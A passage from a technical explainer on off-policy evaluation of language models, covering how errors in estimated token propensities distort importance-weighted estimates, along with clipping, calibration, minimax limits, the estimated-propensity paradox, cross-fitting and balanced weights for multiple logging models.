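| 40% A, 60% B | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

IPS ranks the best policy last. SNIPS does better but wrongly puts "always C" first, because that policy avoids the responses with wrong propensities. Using a stand-in for a closed model could cause a similar error. The stand-in gives too little probability to the closed model's characteristic phrases, so a target that has learned to imitate them would get inflated weights. If raters like the phrases, that target's estimate would be too high even with SNIPS.

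### Errors multiply over tokens

For a language model, $\rho$ is a product over tokens:

$$\rho(x,y) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the true logging probability of every token is 1% higher than the one the analyst uses. The weight of a 200-token response is then $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$ times too large. SNIPS would cancel this factor if every response had 200 tokens. But the factor is only 1.6 for a 50-token response and 54 for a 400-token response, so in a log of mixed lengths the estimate mostly reflects the ratings of long responses.

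Random errors do less damage. Suppose the logarithm of each token's error is drawn independently with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, so a typical error is about 5% in either direction. Over 400 tokens the variances add up to $400 \times 0.05^2 = 1$, so the logarithm of $\rho$ is roughly normal with standard deviation 1. About half the weights are too large and half too small, but the large ones raise the average more than the small ones lower it, so the average of $\rho$ is $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$. If the errors are unrelated to the ratings, IPS overstates the target's value by about 65%. SNIPS is still accurate in a large log, but the extra variation cuts its ESS to about 37% of what it would have been.

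Assuming a mean of zero is optimistic because, as the previous section showed, a stand-in tends to give logged responses too little probability. If the target is the logging policy itself and the errors have the same spread, the average of $\rho$ is $e \approx 2.7$.

Liu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, give a general bound in an appendix. If every step's propensity has a relative error of at most $\delta$, then over $H$ steps

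$$|\text{Bias}| \le \bigl[(1-\delta)^{-H} - 1\bigr]\,V(\pi)$$

With $\delta = 1\%$ and 200 tokens, the bound allows a bias of about 6.5 times the true value. To guarantee a bias below 10%, the analyst would need to know every token's probability to within about 0.05%. The bound assumes the propensities come from separate data. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found that propensities fitted to the same log often give a smaller error than the true ones.

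An example shows that the exponential growth in the proof can actually occur. A logging policy walks down a binary tree of depth $H$, choosing left or right with probability 1/2 each time. The target policy always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf has a reward, equal to 1. The analyst uses $(1-\delta)/2$ as the logging probability of going left at each step on that path. The logging policy reaches the leftmost leaf with probability $2^{-H}$, and a trajectory that reaches it has weight $2^H(1-\delta)^{-H}$. The IPS estimate therefore has mean $(1-\delta)^{-H}$, while the target's true value is 1.

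SNIPS would be exactly right in this tree whenever the log contains the leftmost leaf, because every other path has weight zero. But in a simulation that Liu, Gottesman and colleagues describe, the self-normalized estimate could be off by more than 50% when the estimated propensities were off by 0.06 on average. The agent in the simulation took 15 steps on a map, with five possible moves at each step. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) also reports this simulation.

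Errors on real language models are neither steady nor evenly spread. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* expresses the gap between two programs running the same model as a difference $\varepsilon$ in log-odds. If the first program gives a token probability $p$, the ratio of its probability to the second program's is

$$1 + (1-p)(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.52 for one with probability 0.2. The measured size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on $p$, so large errors occur mainly where the model had several plausible ways to continue. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes responses in which one token had a probability above 0.4 when sampled and about 0.01 when recomputed, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. An analyst who used the recomputed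 value for that token would get a weight at least 40 times too large.

### Clipped, per-token and length-normalized weights

Exact weights are hard to use on long responses even when the propensities are perfect. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the per-token ratios are independent and the ratio at token $t$ has variance $\chi_t^2$, the variance of the full weight is

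$$\prod_{t}(1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$$

With $\chi_t^2 = 0.01$, this is 6.3 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. A log of 20,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each would have an ESS of about 1. Developers who train models on logged responses therefore use weights that vary less but no longer give an estimate of the target's value.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap $C$ with $C$. With true propensities, the average becomes

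$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\min(w, C)\,r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{C}{w}\right) r\right]$$

A response with a weight of $2C$ thus counts for half its share of the target's value. In the original two-response example, a cap of 2 lowers the average IPS estimate from 0.70 to 0.52. With ten ratings, the cap reduces the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.20 and the typical error from 0.32 to 0.27. With a thousand ratings, clipping increases the error, because the variance is already small and clipping adds a bias of 0.18.

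Dividing the clipped sum by the total of the clipped weights gives 0.65 in a large log. This is the value of a policy that gives B 50% of the time, between the logging policy's 20% and the target's 60%. A cap also limits the error from a propensity that is far too low, but it does not reduce the error from one that is too high.

Per-token weights avoid the product altogether. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, explain that they correct the choice of each token but leave the preceding text distributed as the logging policy wrote it. The quantity they target is a linear approximation to the target's value around the logging policy. For evaluation, the corresponding weight is

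$$1 + \sum_t \left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - 1\right)$$

This estimates the logging policy's value plus, for each position, the change in value if the target chose only that token and the logging policy wrote everything else. It misses any benefit that requires the target to choose several tokens together, such as following a different line of argument. Li and colleagues cite a result that the token-level training objective approximates the full one only when the two policies are close in both software and version.

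Zhang, Ye and colleagues propose a compromise for training that weights each token by the product of the ratios up to that point. This is unbiased for their purpose and has lower variance than the full product. It doesn't reduce variance when people judge only the finished response, because the product up to the last token is the full product. It could help with agents that receive rewards before they finish a task.

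Length normalization takes the $|y|$-th root of the weight of a response with $|y|$ tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this for training because a few tokens can otherwise change the weight dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. For evaluation, the root brings the weights far too close to 1. If all responses have 200 tokens, self-normalizing these weights estimates the value of a policy proportional to $\pi_0^{199/200}\,\pi^{1/200}$, which is almost the logging policy.

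The table shows the four weights for a 200-token response when the target gives each token a probability 2% higher than the logging policy does. In the last column, the analyst's propensities are also too low by a factor of 1.01 per token.

| Weight | True propensities | Wrong propensities | What the average estimates with true propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full product | 52 | 384 | The target's value |
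| Product capped at 10 | 10 | 10 | The target's value, with high-weight responses undercounted |
| Per-token | 5.0 | 7.0 | A linear approximation around the logging policy |
| Length-normalized | 1.02 | 1.03 | Nearly the logging policy's value |

The milder weights are less sensitive both to wrong propensities and to real differences between the target and the logging policy. That can be acceptable in training, where each update is small and only has to go in a useful direction. But an evaluator cannot use them to determine whether the target would score 0.6 or 0.7, because the estimate stays close to the average of the logged ratings.

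### Calibrating estimated propensities

Another approach is to improve the propensities before using them. Estimated propensities are calibrated if, for example, the logging policy took the action in 30% of the cases where the estimate is 0.3. Raghu and colleagues studied calibration in hospital records of patients with sepsis, where the actions were 25 combinations of drug doses and the doctors' policy had to be estimated. They measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the estimated and actual treatment frequencies. For the most severely ill patients, it was 0.43 for a neural network and 0.20 for a nearest-neighbor method, which looks up what doctors did for similar patients. The comparison somewhat favors the nearest-neighbor method, since the "actual" frequencies also came from nearest neighbors, in held-out data.

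The estimates of policy value are better evidence. Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two groups and used one group's records to estimate the average outcome of the other. With self-normalized weights and a random split, the mean squared error was 2.48 for nearest neighbors and 4.04 for the neural network. When the groups had received different treatment, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice between nearest neighbors and the neural network made almost no difference, because the result depended mostly on the outcome model.

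Calibrated propensities do not guarantee calibrated weights. In *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual measure of calibration is based on the difference between the true and estimated probability, whereas the error in a weight depends on their ratio. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the difference is only 0.009 but the weight is ten times too large. Their method sorts the records by estimated propensity, groups neighbors, and replaces each weight with the inverse of the share of the group that received the action. The weights never increase as the estimated propensity rises. This removes the average error within each group, but a bias remains if the remaining errors are related to the outcome.

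Calibration of this kind requires actions that recur, so an analyst can't use it on whole responses with estimated probabilities like $10^{-80}$. An analyst can check single tokens, such as whether those with an estimated probability of 0.3 appear 30% of the time, and can fit a missing temperature setting this way. But a model can pass that test on average and still assign slightly low probabilities throughout one type of response, and those errors multiply across the response's tokens.

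*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates a different kind of weight, based on how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. Calibration reduced the error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of control tasks, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a simulated pole-balancing task. In such tasks, many histories lead to the same situation, which keeps these weights smaller than a product over all steps. In text generation, the situation is the entire preceding text, so only one history leads to it and the weight is again a product over all steps.

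### Discounting uncertain propensities

Zhang, Chen and colleagues keep the estimated propensities but multiply each weight $w$ by a factor $\phi$ that takes their uncertainty into account. They choose $\phi$ to minimize

$$\lambda\,(\rho\,\phi - 1)^2 + w^2\phi^2$$

The first term limits bias, the second limits variance, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Since $\rho$ is unknown, the method computes a confidence interval for the true propensity and minimizes the worst case within it. With no uncertainty, the solution would be to multiply each weight $w$ by $\phi = \lambda/(\lambda + w^2)$. With $\lambda = 100$, a weight of 3 becomes 2.75, a weight of 10 becomes 5, and a weight of 100 becomes 0.99. Very large weights therefore count for less than moderate ones, on the grounds that they are probably mistakes. Greater uncertainty reduces large weights further.

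The measured benefit of the discount is small. In one synthetic test, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the weights to train recommenders and measured the share of the top five recommendations that were relevant. The share was 0.561 with the discount, 0.559 with the true propensities, 0.555 with no weights and 0.552 with ordinary clipped weights. These figures describe the trained recommenders, not the accuracy of an estimated policy value.

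The method also needs believable intervals, but its intervals rely on the assumption that the propensity model can match the true logging policy, which a stand-in for a closed model generally cannot do. Even if it could, the uncertainties of the individual tokens add up, so the interval for a long response could span several orders of magnitude.

### The best any estimator can do

In *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021) study how well any estimator could perform. They consider a single prompt with $k$ possible responses, $n$ ratings between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and the worst possible assignment of ratings to responses. An estimator is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller mean squared error in that worst case. They establish this optimality up to constant factors.

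If the logging policy is known, the best achievable error is of the order

$$r_{\max}^2\left\{\pi(S)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \notin S}\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}\right\}$$

where $S$ is a set of responses with very large weights and $\pi(S)$ is the target's total probability of giving one of them. The optimal strategy is to use IPS outside $S$ and give up on the responses inside it. Scoring them all as zero is good enough, because the log contains almost no information about them. This justifies discarding the largest weights, with a cut-off that depends on $n$ and on both policies. In a simulation with rare responses and $n = 1.5k$, the error of this estimator fell in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for plain IPS.

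Without propensities, the natural choice is what Ma and colleagues call the plug-in estimator. It averages the ratings of each response, counting unseen responses as zero, and sums these averages weighted by the target's probability of giving each response. An unknown logging policy might almost never give the responses that are most likely under the target, and then no estimator can guarantee anything useful. Ma and colleagues therefore compare each estimator's error with that of the best estimator that uses the propensities. For a target that can give $s$ different responses, the plug-in estimator's error is at most about $s$ times as large. When $n$ is at least of the order of $k/\log k$, no estimator without the propensities can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

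Partial knowledge helps if it rules out rare responses. Suppose the analyst knows only that every response has a propensity of at least $\nu$:

- If $\nu$ is at least $(\log k)/n$, the plug-in estimator does as well, up to a constant, as one that knows the propensities.
- If $\nu$ is between about $1/(n \log k)$ and $(\log k)/n$, the plug-in estimator suffers from unseen responses, and a more elaborate correction based on how often each response appears can do better.
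- If $\nu$ is below about $1/(n \log k)$, the worst-case error stays at a constant fraction of $r_{\max}^2$ for every estimator.

Free-form text is far inside the last range. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token responses, so at least one has a propensity of $10^{-1000}$ or less, while the threshold for 20,000 ratings is around $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The plug-in estimate would be close to zero, because almost none of the target's responses would match a logged response word for word.

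With known propensities, by contrast, the error formula depends on how much the target and logging policies differ and does not include the number of possible responses. If the two policies are identical, the error is of the order of $r_{\max}^2/n$ even if no response occurs twice.

The pessimistic results for unknown propensities allow two nearly identical answers to have unrelated ratings. Real ratings are more regular, and a reward model can use that regularity to predict the rating of an answer nobody has judged. A propensity model similarly relies on patterns in how the logging policy writes. When nearly every response in the log is unique, an analyst without the true propensities has to rely on at least one of these two kinds of regularity.

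## Why can estimated probabilities do better than the true ones?

A propensity estimated from the log can give a more accurate result than the true propensity, even when the analyst knows the true one. Suppose a logging policy gives response A or response B with probability 1/2 each. A log of 100 responses happens to contain 60 A's, with an average rating of 0.7, and the target policy always gives A. With the true propensity, each A has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B a weight of zero, so the IPS estimate is

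$$\frac{60 \times 2 \times 0.7}{100} = 0.84$$

If the analyst uses the share of A's in the log as the propensity, each A gets a weight of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. The estimate is then 0.70, which is the average rating of A.

The log has ten more A's than expected, and with the true propensity those ten raise the target's estimated value. With the same propensity, a log with 40 A's would give 0.56. The estimated propensity corrects for chance variation in the number of A's, but not in their ratings. If the people who rated A were unusually generous, both estimates are too high.

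SNIPS would also give 0.70 here, because every A has the same weight. The two methods differ when the target can give several responses. In the frozen-rice log with seven A's and three B's, the estimated propensities are 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are 0.57 and 2, and the estimate is 0.70, which is exactly the true value. IPS gave 0.95 and SNIPS gave 0.76. Raters there always give the same score to the same response, so estimated propensities give 0.70 for any log that contains both responses.

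When a log of ten has no B's, the estimate is only 0.16, because the estimated propensity of A is then 1. About one log in nine is like this, so the typical error over all logs of ten is 0.18, compared with 0.32 for IPS and 0.12 for SNIPS. Estimating propensities by counting responses gives the same result as the plug-in estimator of Ma and colleagues and has the same weakness when responses are missing.

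### The part of the noise that estimation removes

Suppose the ratings are 1 or 0 and 70% of raters like A. With true propensities, the variance of a single weighted rating $wr$ is 0.91. Part of that variance comes from whether the logged response was A. Let $s$ be 0.5 for an A and −0.5 for a B, so that the average of $s$ is the share of A's in the log minus 0.5. The covariance of $wr$ with $s$ is 0.35 and the variance of $s$ is 0.25, so each extra percentage point of A's raises the IPS estimate by 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 points on average. Ten extra points raise it by 0.14, from 0.70 to 0.84.

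Estimating the propensity subtracts this predictable part of the error. The variance that remains is

$$\text{Var}(wr) - \frac{\text{Cov}(wr, s)^2}{\text{Var}(s)} = 0.91 - \frac{0.35^2}{0.25} = 0.42$$

With 100 ratings, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.095 to about 0.065.

The subtraction has a geometric meaning. If we draw random errors as arrows whose lengths are their standard deviations, uncorrelated errors are at right angles. Estimating the propensities removes the component of the IPS error that points along $s$ and leaves the shorter, perpendicular component. Henmi and Eguchi (2004) give a general geometric account in *A paradox concerning nuisance parameters and projected estimating functions*. A nuisance parameter is one the analyst needs but has no interest in, such as a propensity. Knowing its true value usually makes an estimate more precise, but they show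 that it can make the estimate less precise. A right angle between two components of a projection, one for the quantity of interest and one for the nuisance parameter, is enough to cause this.

### How statisticians found the paradox

The result comes from research on medical and social data, where the "action" is a treatment. According to *When is the estimated propensity score better?* (Su, Mou and colleagues, 2023), Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin reported evidence in the 1980s that estimated propensities can work better than true ones, and Rosenbaum gave a heuristic argument in 1987 that they work better for weighting.

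Robins, Mark and Newey (1992), in *Estimating Exposure Effects by Modelling the Expectation of Exposure Conditional on Confounders*, gave a more general proof and a striking example. They studied how current smoking affects the volume of air a man can breathe out in one second, using data on 2,713 men. A logistic regression predicted each man's probability of smoking, $p_i$, from 22 characteristics such as age, height and past smoking. With $S_i = 1$ for smokers, 0 for others, and $Y_i$ for the volume, their estimate of the effect was

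$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i Y_i\,(S_i - p_i)}{\sum_i S_i\,(S_i - p_i)}$$

The estimated effect was a loss of 0.113 liters, with a standard error of 0.030. Nobody knew the true probabilities, but if the regression is correct, using them would have given a standard error of 0.182, which is too large to rule out an effect of zero.

Most of this gain doesn't need a detailed model. When Robins and colleagues replaced the 22 characteristics with a single number, the overall share of smokers, estimating that number still reduced the variance by a factor of about 17. This is probably because lung volumes are several liters, while the effect is about a tenth of a liter, so even slightly more smokers than expected in the sample would add a large error. Subtracting the average volume from every measurement would remove much of that error.

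*Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score* (Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, 2003) proves that sufficiently flexible estimates of the propensity achieve the lowest possible variance in large samples. It explains why with a case much like the 60-of-100 example, but with two kinds of subject. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and 90% of raters like A on the easy ones while only 50% like it on the hard ones. The logging policy still gives A half the time for both kinds.

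| Method | Variance of one weighted rating | Standard deviation with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True propensity, 1/2 | 0.91 | 0.095 |
| Share of A's in the whole log | 0.42 | 0.065 |
| Separate share of A's for easy and hard prompts | 0.38 | 0.062 |
| True propensity, with 0.7 subtracted from each rating and added back afterwards | 0.42 | 0.065 |

Estimating separate shares for easy and hard prompts helps even though the logging policy treats them alike. A log might by chance have too many A's on easy prompts and too few on hard ones, and only the separate shares correct for that.

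Hirano and colleagues explain the apparent paradox by noting that IPS doesn't use all the available information. An analyst who knows that the propensity is 1/2 also knows that A's should make up half of each kind of prompt, but IPS uses the 1/2 only as a divisor. When they add the missing information as extra equations, they get the same estimator as with estimated shares. They also suggest combining the two approaches by starting the propensity model from the true propensity and letting the data adjust it.

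The last row of the table shows that true propensities, when combined with the subtraction that Jeunen and Gupta studied, can work as well as estimating the overall share. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020) divides the benefit of estimation into a correction for chance imbalances and an implicit regression on variables that predict the outcome, and treats the second as a reason to choose a better estimator. *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (2023) confirms that estimated propensities do better for ordinary weighting with discrete variables, but finds that a modified estimator can gain precision from knowing the true ones.

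### Conditions for the gain

If the propensity model can't match the logging policy, a bias remains however large the log is. In one simulation, Su and colleagues fitted a logistic model without a constant term to data in which the true constant was −0.1. Omitting the constant changes a propensity near one half by about 2.5 percentage points. The estimates had large biases, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

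The proofs also require strong overlap, meaning that every propensity is above some fixed positive number. The fit must be efficient, as maximum likelihood is in large samples, and it must use the same records as the evaluation. If the analyst instead estimates the propensity of A from a separate log of 100 responses, of which 47 are A's, the estimate for the original log is 60 × 0.7 / 47 ≈ 0.89. This is worse than the 0.84 from the true propensity, because the chance variation in the two logs is unrelated.

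Finally, the log must be large relative to the model. Su and colleagues studied logistic models with $d$ parameters and $n$ records, and proved that IPS with estimated propensities keeps its variance advantage only if $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. Below that, a bias of order $d/n$ exceeds the random error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Estimating and subtracting this bias lowers the required $n$ to order $d^{3/2}$. In simulations with 1,000 records, true and estimated propensities gave similar errors up to about 60 parameters, and beyond that the estimated ones gave larger errors.

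### Tests with sequences of decisions

Hanna and colleagues tested the idea on agents that make many decisions in a row. In their first experiment, an agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid for up to 100 steps, choosing among four directions at each step. They estimated the logging policy by counting how often the agent chose each direction in each square. Over 100 trials, using estimated propensities instead of the true ones reduced the mean squared error of ordinary IPS, self-normalized IPS and a doubly robust estimator.

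They also compared sources of data for the estimate:

- Propensities from the evaluation log alone beat the true ones at every sample size.
- Propensities from a separate log gave a high error in small samples, and in large samples only approached the accuracy of the true ones.
- Propensities from both logs combined started badly but improved faster than the true ones as the data grew, since the combined counts partly reflected the luck in the evaluation log.

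The benefit depended on the estimator and on the task. In another task, an agent steered a point toward a goal for 20 steps by choosing continuous accelerations. Estimated propensities improved ordinary IPS but made little difference to the self-normalized form, presumably because self-normalization had already removed much of the same noise. Hanna and colleagues also tested two simulated robot tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using a neural network fitted to 400 runs as the propensity model. They repeated each comparison 200 times. Estimated propensities reduced the error in Hopper, but the improvement in HalfCheetah was not statistically significant.

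A finding that was harder to explain came from a task with five states and two actions. The logging policy ignored the past, yet estimated propensities conditioned on the agent's entire history gave an error of about $10^{-31}$ with enough runs, which is zero up to rounding. The reward depended only on the agent's choices, so correcting for luck in those choices removed all the error. With few runs, though, only the model without history did better than the true propensities, and the full-history model did worse.

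Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain both results. Let $\hat V_k$ be the IPS estimate when the propensity model sees the last $k$ steps, and let $G$ be the total reward of a run. If the propensity model is correct, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(\hat V_k) = \frac{1}{n}\text{Var}\bigl(\text{Proj}_k(wG)\bigr) + O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T} R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

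The first term is the variance in large samples. $\text{Proj}_k$ removes the components of the weighted reward that correlate with the fitted parameters, just as the subtraction above removed the component along $s$. A longer history adds parameters and so removes more components, which means this term never increases as $k$ grows.

The second term bounds how much bias contributes in finite samples. Here $T$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the largest ratio of target to logging probability at any step, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability the model can assign, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound increases with $k$ and exponentially with $T$, but it shrinks faster than the variance as the log grows.

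Zhou and colleagues checked the theory on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. In large samples, estimating the propensities from a longer history generally reduced the error of two estimators: a version of IPS that weights each step's reward separately, and a doubly robust estimator with a wrong reward model. Both were more biased than with the true propensities. In theory, a longer history does not change the doubly robust estimator's large-sample error if the reward model is correct. Adding history increased the error when the weights were based on how often each policy reaches a situation.

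### Does the paradox carry over to text?

The tasks in these experiments have a few actions that recur, or policies simple enough for a small model to learn. Some language-model systems are similar. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates policies that choose which tool a health coach uses and what style it replies in, without reweighting the text. Classifiers estimated the probability of each choice from features of the conversation and the user. The estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 on average for tools and 0.050 for styles. Estimation was hard even for this small problem, with only 23 sessions, and calculating the joint propensity also required assuming that tool and style are chosen independently given those features.

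The usual propensity model for complete responses is a language model fine-tuned on the log, one of the substitutes Xu and colleagues use. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues recommended a version of this in the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they fine-tune a substitute on only the preferred responses.

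That choice would distort an evaluation, though it may suit training. The preferred response is the better of two, so if raters were perfectly consistent, its probability would follow the best-of-n formula with $n = 2$. The very best responses would then get twice their true propensity, and so half their proper weight, while the worst would get far too much weight. An evaluator should therefore fit the model to the preferred and rejected responses together.

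Even then, there are reasons to doubt that the paradox helps with long text. These reasons are inferred from the theory, because Hanna and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues experimented on grids, carts and simulated robots, not text.

Fine-tuning usually adjusts millions of parameters, which is an obvious difficulty. If the rule $n \approx d^2$ applied to language models, 20,000 ratings would be enough for about 140 parameters, or about 740 with the bias correction. These figures are rough, because Su and colleagues proved the rule only for logistic models, and a fine-tuned network may behave as if it had far fewer parameters than it does.

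A longer history also can't reduce the variance here, because a language model's token probabilities already depend on all the preceding text. Nor does the bias term guarantee that the bias is small. With 200 tokens and a largest ratio of only 1.1, the factor $C^{2T}$ is about $4 \times 10^{16}$, although this is an upper bound and doesn't show that the actual bias is large.

The most serious problem is that responses rarely repeat. In the 60-of-100 example, the estimated propensity of 0.6 is higher than the true one because A was overrepresented, and the higher value is useful because the log still contains 60 ratings of A to average. When each prompt and response occurs only once, a flexible enough model can memorize the log and give every logged response a probability close to 1. Each importance weight is then close to the target policy's probability of the response, and the IPS estimate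 is close to zero.

SNIPS can't fix this, because dividing by the total weight leaves an estimate that depends almost entirely on the shortest and most predictable responses in the log. If the target policy gives each token a probability of about 0.5, a memorized 20-token response gets a weight of about $10^{-6}$, and a memorized 200-token response gets about $10^{-60}$.

Fine-tuning normally stops well before complete memorization, but milder overfitting also matters. Fitting a correct model with $d$ parameters by maximum likelihood raises the average log-probability of the $n$ logged responses above its true value by about $d/(2n)$, if the log has many more tokens than the model has parameters. With 20,000 responses and 20,000 parameters, the excess is 0.5, which makes a typical weight about 40% too small. Overfitting can also be uneven, since a model may memorize a stock refusal that occurs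 hundreds of times but not a rare answer.

Hanna and colleagues observed this progression in Hopper. Early in training, the network gave the logged actions too little probability, and the estimated policy value was too high. As training continued, the probabilities rose, the weights shrank and the estimate became too low. The error was smallest around the point where the estimate crossed the true value, slightly before the network began to overfit. Stopping where the network best predicted held-out runs still gave a smaller error than the true propensities, but not the smallest possible. Similarly, a network with one hidden layer had about 25% less error than the two-layer network that predicted held-out runs best. Hanna and colleagues found no rule for locating the best stopping point.

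### What cross-fitting gains and loses

Cross-fitting prevents a model from memorizing the responses it will weight. The analyst divides the log into parts and estimates the propensities for each part with a model fitted on the other parts. *Variable Selection for Causal Inference via Outcome-Adaptive Random Forest* (2021) describes the simplest version, which fits the model on one half, evaluates on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Without the swap, only half the data would be used for evaluation. In simulations of treatment effects, *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) found that splitting removed the bias from overfitting but increased the variance, and that cross-fitting recovered much of the lost precision.

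For a simple model, cross-fitting can even keep most of the correction for luck. Suppose the 60 A's are divided into 35 in one half of the log and 25 in the other. The first half uses a propensity of 25/50 = 0.5 and the second uses 35/50 = 0.7, so the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{35 \times 0.7}{0.5} + \frac{25 \times 0.7}{0.7}\right) = 0.74$$

This is much closer to 0.70 than to 0.84. Across both halves combined, a surplus of A's raises both the number of A's and the estimated propensities they are divided by. When the propensities come from a completely separate log, as in the experiments of Hanna and colleagues, the two are not linked.

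With text, the parts of the log have less in common. If refusals happen to be overrepresented throughout the log, a propensity model fitted on one half can learn this and correct for it in the other. It cannot correct for a particular paragraph that appears only once, by chance. So for most of the variation between long responses, cross-fitted propensities probably behave more like propensities estimated from a separate log, and can at best approach the accuracy of the true ones.

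Cross-fitting also reverses the direction of the error, because a cross-fitted model, like any stand-in, tends to make the weights too large. In the example with 20,000 parameters, the typical weight would go from about 40% too small to about 65% too large. This error is less dangerous because it shrinks as the model improves, whereas memorizing the log improves a model's training score while making the weights worse. Analysts can also use the held-out log-probabilities to compare propensity models fairly, although the best predictor may not give the best estimate, as the Hopper results showed.

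An analyst who can re-score the log may not need a large propensity model. If they know which model wrote the responses but not its temperature, they can fit the temperature to 20,000 responses by maximum likelihood with almost no risk of overfitting. When the recomputed probabilities are otherwise right, the theory predicts that in a large log the fitted temperature will do at least as well as the true one. The gain would probably be small, since a single parameter corrects only for responses that are, by chance, more predictable or more surprising than usual.

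## How should responses pooled from several models be weighted?

When several models wrote the responses in a log, an analyst who can re-score them has a choice of denominators. One is the response's probability under the model that wrote it. The other is its probability under the mixture policy. If models $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ wrote shares $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ of the log, the mixture probability is

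$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\pi_k(y \mid x)$$

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) compares two estimators. Naive IPS divides by the response's probability under the model that produced it, while balanced IPS divides by its probability under the mixture of models. Both are right on average, but balanced IPS can be far more precise.

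### Naive and balanced weights

Suppose two models each wrote half of the responses in a log. Model 1 gives response A with probability 0.9, and model 2 gives it with probability 0.1. Otherwise, they give response B. The target gives A half the time. Raters score every response 1, so the target's value is 1.

Naive IPS weights an A by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 if model 1 wrote it and by 0.5/0.1 = 5 if model 2 wrote it, although the text and the rating are the same. The average squared weight is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 ≈ 2.78, so the variance per response is 2.78 − 1 = 1.78, and an estimate from 100 responses has a standard deviation of 0.13. Balanced IPS divides by the mixture's probability of A, which is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so every weight is 1 and the variance is zero.

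The balanced weight is the average of the naive weights a response could have had. Model 1 wrote 90% of the A's, and 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. In general, the probability that model $k$ wrote a given response is $\alpha_k\pi_k/\pi_{\text{mix}}$, and

$$\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k\,\pi_k(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x)}$$

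Balanced weights therefore remove the noise that comes from which model happened to write a response. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the variance of balanced IPS never exceeds that of naive IPS. Balanced IPS also needs less overlap, because only one of the models, rather than all of them, has to be able to produce any given response that the target can produce.

The difference in overlap matters for long responses. Suppose the target is identical to model 1, and model 2 writes in a different style, so its typical response is thousands of times less likely under model 1. The naive weights are 1 for model 1's responses and close to 0 for nearly all of model 2's. In theory, a few enormous weights make up the difference, but a real log will almost never contain one, so the naive estimate will usually be about half the true value. The balanced weights are about 2 for model 1's responses and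 0 for model 2's, which gives the correct value.

Balanced weights are also bounded if the target generated some of the logged responses. If it generated 10% of them, the mixture probability of any response is at least a tenth of the target's, so no weight can exceed 10, however long the response. Adding 500 newly rated responses from the target to a log of 20,000 old ones would therefore limit every weight to at most 41. *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers* (2026) studies the related question of how many records to buy from each of several logging policies when their prices differ.

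### Should some models count for more?

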